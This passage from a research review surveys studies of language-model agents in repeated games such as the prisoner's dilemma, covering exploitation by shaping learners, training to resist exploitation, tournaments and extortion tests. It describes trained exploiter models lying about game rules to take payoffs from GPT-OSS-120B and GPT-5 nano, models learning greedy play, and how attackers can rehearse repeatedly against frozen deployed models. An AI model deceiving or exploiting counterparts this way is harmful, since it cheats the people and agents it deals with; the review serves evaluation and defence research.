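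| Modified prisoner's dilemma | As above, but the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 / 1.00 | 5.88 / 2.86 |

Extra information alone did not explain the shaper's advantage. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current match, both still ended up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Changing the prompt had a larger effect. When the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, the shaper earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53.

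#### Extortion or exploitation

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper exploited the learner. With these payoffs, no policy can earn more than 3.67 a round against an opponent that averages at least 1, the payoff for mutual defection. The shaper earned 3.96, so it must have defected while the learner cooperated in about 96 per cent of rounds. The learner could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to at least 1 by always defecting.

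A likely reason it did not is that policy gradients learn only from moves the agent tries, so a model that almost always cooperates gets little data on the rewards of defecting. When the researchers listed the two moves in reverse order, both models began by cooperating in about 99 per cent of rounds, and in some runs neither policy changed. Shaping succeeded there only after they added a bonus for trying both moves.

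In the main experiment, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally reduced it almost to zero. The middle phase may have resembled an extortion strategy, but Garcia Segura and colleagues did not compare the shaper's policy with the extortion formulas or freeze it to see whether a new learner would give in.

Matching pennies is also exploitation, because the learner became predictable when it could have broken even by playing at random.

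Chicken comes closest to extortion in the strict sense. If the shaper always drives straight, it gets 3 and the learner gets 1 when the learner swerves, and both get −5 when they crash. The shaper's gain over the crash payoff is therefore always 8/6 of the learner's, an extortion factor of about 1.33 if the crash is treated as mutual defection. Swerving is the learner's best reply, so it is not a mistake.

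In Stag Hunt and the modified prisoner's dilemma, shaping helped both players. The modified game shows that the same method can lead to cooperation if the shaper's reward favours it, but a developer would have to choose that reward deliberately.

#### Learners that start by defecting

The researchers used different labels for the moves to create learners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. The shapers finally earned 3.99, 3.95 and 3.98 against these learners, which earned 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07. The shapers reduced their own cooperation sooner against the more cooperative learners. They had to entice learners that mostly defected at first for longer before they could exploit them.

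All of this evidence comes from one model with about two billion parameters. Each shaper also trained alongside the learner it later faced, so the scores do not measure how well it would do against an unfamiliar learner.

### Training language models to resist exploitation

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth et al., 2025) first shows that ordinary reinforcement learning did not preserve the cooperative habits that language models bring from their earlier training. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all learned to play greedily when they trained in self-play for their own payoffs.

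The researchers used three ten-round games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5/3/1/0 and neutral labels for the moves. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 to a player, by submitting claims at the same time. If the claims exceed the supply, each player receives a share in proportion to its claim. In Trust-and-Split, each player at first sees only its own rock, paper or scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. The players exchange messages, claim coins and then see each other's hands. Together they earn the most if they are honest and give the coins to whoever values them more.

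To train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, which rewards helping the opponent after good experiences and harming it after bad ones. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with seven billion parameters, and made two changes to the method:

- They ran several games with the same random seed and compared each game's payoff with the average of the others. This separates the effect of an agent's decisions from the luck of the item values, without a second network to estimate future payoffs.
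- Half of the time, the agent played an earlier version of itself. This kept some variety among its opponents.

The table gives average payoffs per round, with the first-named player's payoff first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and defectors follow fixed rules. In Trust-and-Split, they are language models, with cooperators trained for the players' combined payoff and defectors for their own.

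| Pairing | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Two cooperators | About 128 each | 49.9 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment agent and defector | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |

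The trained agents lost little to defectors, but in Split No-Comm a cooperator earned about a fifth less with one of them than with another cooperator. Part of this loss comes from two of the eight training runs, which failed and ended in persistent defection. If those two agents played exactly like the fixed defector, the other six averaged about 131 while the cooperator averaged 114, which is much fairer but still unequal.

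In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents earned an average payoff of 2.96 a round with each other. Removing the Advantage Alignment term reduced this to 1.00. Removing earlier versions of the agents as opponents lowered the average in Split No-Comm from 111 to 83. Removing the comparison between games with the same seed lowered the average in Trust-and-Split from 41 to 27.

Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

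#### Exploiters against frozen models

Piche and colleagues also trained new exploiters against frozen models, as the first part of the acceptance test requires. In Trust-and-Split, they used the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as the exploiter and GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, as its target. After about 50 training steps, the exploiter began to earn more at the target's expense. One trick was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more. GPT-OSS-120B, which did little reasoning before each answer, accepted these claims.

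An exploiter also learned to take advantage of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, although the researchers ran this test only once. The run took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost $300 in fees. New exploiters, however, learned to cooperate when they faced frozen Advantage Alignment agents.

This is better evidence of resistance than earlier tests of Advantage Alignment against constant defectors. But it covers only one training algorithm for the exploiter, and different algorithms have found different weaknesses in other agents. The agents were also frozen, so it doesn't show whether a shaper could steer an agent that was still learning.

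The training method is unreliable. Some runs failed in each game, and all three attempts to train Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, collapsed into malformed text. Giving the Advantage Alignment term too much weight also caused problems, because agents could increase the term by doing badly themselves. Lee and colleagues failed to reproduce the original algorithm's prisoner's dilemma result, and the researchers' success here is not an independent replication because several of them helped develop that algorithm. They have, however, released their code.

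### Tournaments of untrained models

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested models without further training. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies instead of choosing individual moves. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three styles of prompt. ChatGPT-4o then converted the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. A developer can inspect such a program before using it, which is harder with a model that chooses each move as it plays.

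The cooperative and neutral strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat. When aggressive strategies played cooperative ones under the standard prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points and its cooperative ones 1.55. Claude's aggressive strategies averaged 1.42 and its cooperative ones 1.41. Cooperative strategies earned about 3 with each other, so aggression lowered the aggressor's own payoff. ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies gained about twice as much over the mutual defection payoff as its cooperative ones did, but these are averages over many strategies, so they cannot show that any one strategy enforced that ratio.

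In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models. Both studies simulated populations of 12 players, four with each attitude. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each simulation ended when only one attitude remained. The table gives the percentage of simulations that ended with only aggressive players. If payoffs had no effect, the percentage would be 33%.

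| Model | Standard prompt | Standard prompt, with 10% of moves flipped | After the model criticised and rewrote its strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 24 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 20 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 31 | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 | 14 | 4 |

Errors helped aggressive players in every case, as tit-for-tat's weakness under noise would suggest. Rewriting also helped them, but not always by making them more aggressive. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewriting cut the difference in cooperation rates between cooperative and aggressive strategies from 56 percentage points to 16. Its rewritten aggressive strategies earned 2.82 against cooperative ones, which earned 2.77.

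Zúñiga Bolívar also notes that a later study by Willis's team, which used hundreds of agents and a different rule for spreading strategies, found worse outcomes with newer models. Cooperation therefore may not improve with each generation of models.

When models choose each move themselves, their behaviour varies more. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven evolutionary tournaments with models including Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile populations, where they did badly as a result. The ten classic strategies in these tournaments did not include an extortioner.

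Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models against 240 classical strategies, in matches that lasted 50 rounds or had a 5 per cent chance of ending after each round. They report that the models matched or outperformed the best classical strategies. A collection of this size probably includes extortioners, as Knight and colleagues' did, but the paper gives no separate scores against them.

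This is weak evidence for choosing a model. The main text does not name the models, and it gives contradictory accounts of whether they adapt faster than people. The models also reportedly cooperated in 81.4 per cent of rounds against fixed strategies and averaged 4.25 points. With payoffs of 5/3/1/0, a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37, so the two figures cannot describe the same rounds.

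Newer models have superseded all the named models in these tournaments. The older models' scores are useful for comparing test designs, but they do not show how a current model would play.

### Tests with extortionate opponents

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test. It paired open models with the strong and mild extortion and generosity programs from Hilbe and colleagues' human experiment. The models had seven to twelve billion parameters and included Llama 3.1, Gemma 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3. Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each program.

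Jung and colleagues measured how much more a model cooperated with generous programs than with extortionate ones. They also measured how much less likely a model was to cooperate after being betrayed than after mutual cooperation.

Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating after being betrayed. Reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer, tended to favour immediate payoffs, which undermined cooperation. A brief reminder to maximise the total payoff across all rounds made several reasoning models more reciprocal, so some of their failures came from how they understood the task rather than from a lack of ability.

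Cooperating with these extortioners may be reasonable, because the programs never change and giving in is the best reply. A model's failure to retaliate is more worrying, since a constant defector can exploit it too. The experiment also measured only resistance. Testing restraint would require checking whether the models themselves impose unfair terms on weaker opponents.

Most other recent tests leave out extortioners. In some conditions of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), models play against fixed strategies, but these are deterministic, which excludes Press and Dyson's extortioners because they must sometimes defect at random after mutual cooperation. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) compares a model's stated reasoning with its internal activity in 250 games, but none of the model's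 five opponents is extortionate.

Methods that classify a model's strategy have the same gap. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise standard strategies such as tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift, then applied the best one to ten-round games. The classifier had no category for extortion, so at best it could mark its classification of an extortioner as uncertain. A ten-round game also provides only nine responses from which to estimate four cooperation probabilities.

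### How far the findings carry over to deployment

Exact extortion factors carry over least to language model agents because they require a small set of moves, known payoffs and many repetitions. A real negotiation may involve dozens of terms, private valuations and only one meeting. The generous policy is limited in the same way.

Language also makes new attacks possible. The exploiter in Trust-and-Split changed what the agent believed about the rules, which an opponent in a matrix game can't do. Honest communication can fail as well. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), groups of five agents announced their moves before playing. Models from different providers interpreted the announcements differently, which caused payoff gaps that appeared immediately and lasted all ten rounds. The overall cooperation rate could hide these gaps, so an evaluator would need to check each agent's payoff.

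ShapeLLM's attack would be harder against a deployed model whose weights do not change during use. The attacker's conversations would have to enter the data for later training, where they would normally make up a small share. Each one would therefore have less effect, as happens when a naive learner averages over a large batch of matches. The risk is greater for an agent that trains continually on its interactions with a few partners.

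Frozen weights make another kind of attack easier, in which the attacker practises on the target itself. Attackers normally have to practise on simulated opponents because real ones cannot be reset. But a deployed model without lasting memory resets with every new conversation, so an attacker can try again as often as its budget and the provider's limits allow. The attack on GPT-5 nano shows that this can be affordable.

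The finding that selfish training tends to produce greedy agents is more likely to carry over, since Piche and colleagues saw it in several model families and in games with messages and private information. Developers who train agents on negotiation results should therefore test them for greed, even if the original model was cooperative. They should let their exploiters lie about the rules and payoffs, and should repeat each test with different wording, because changing only the labels can make a mostly cooperative model usually defect.
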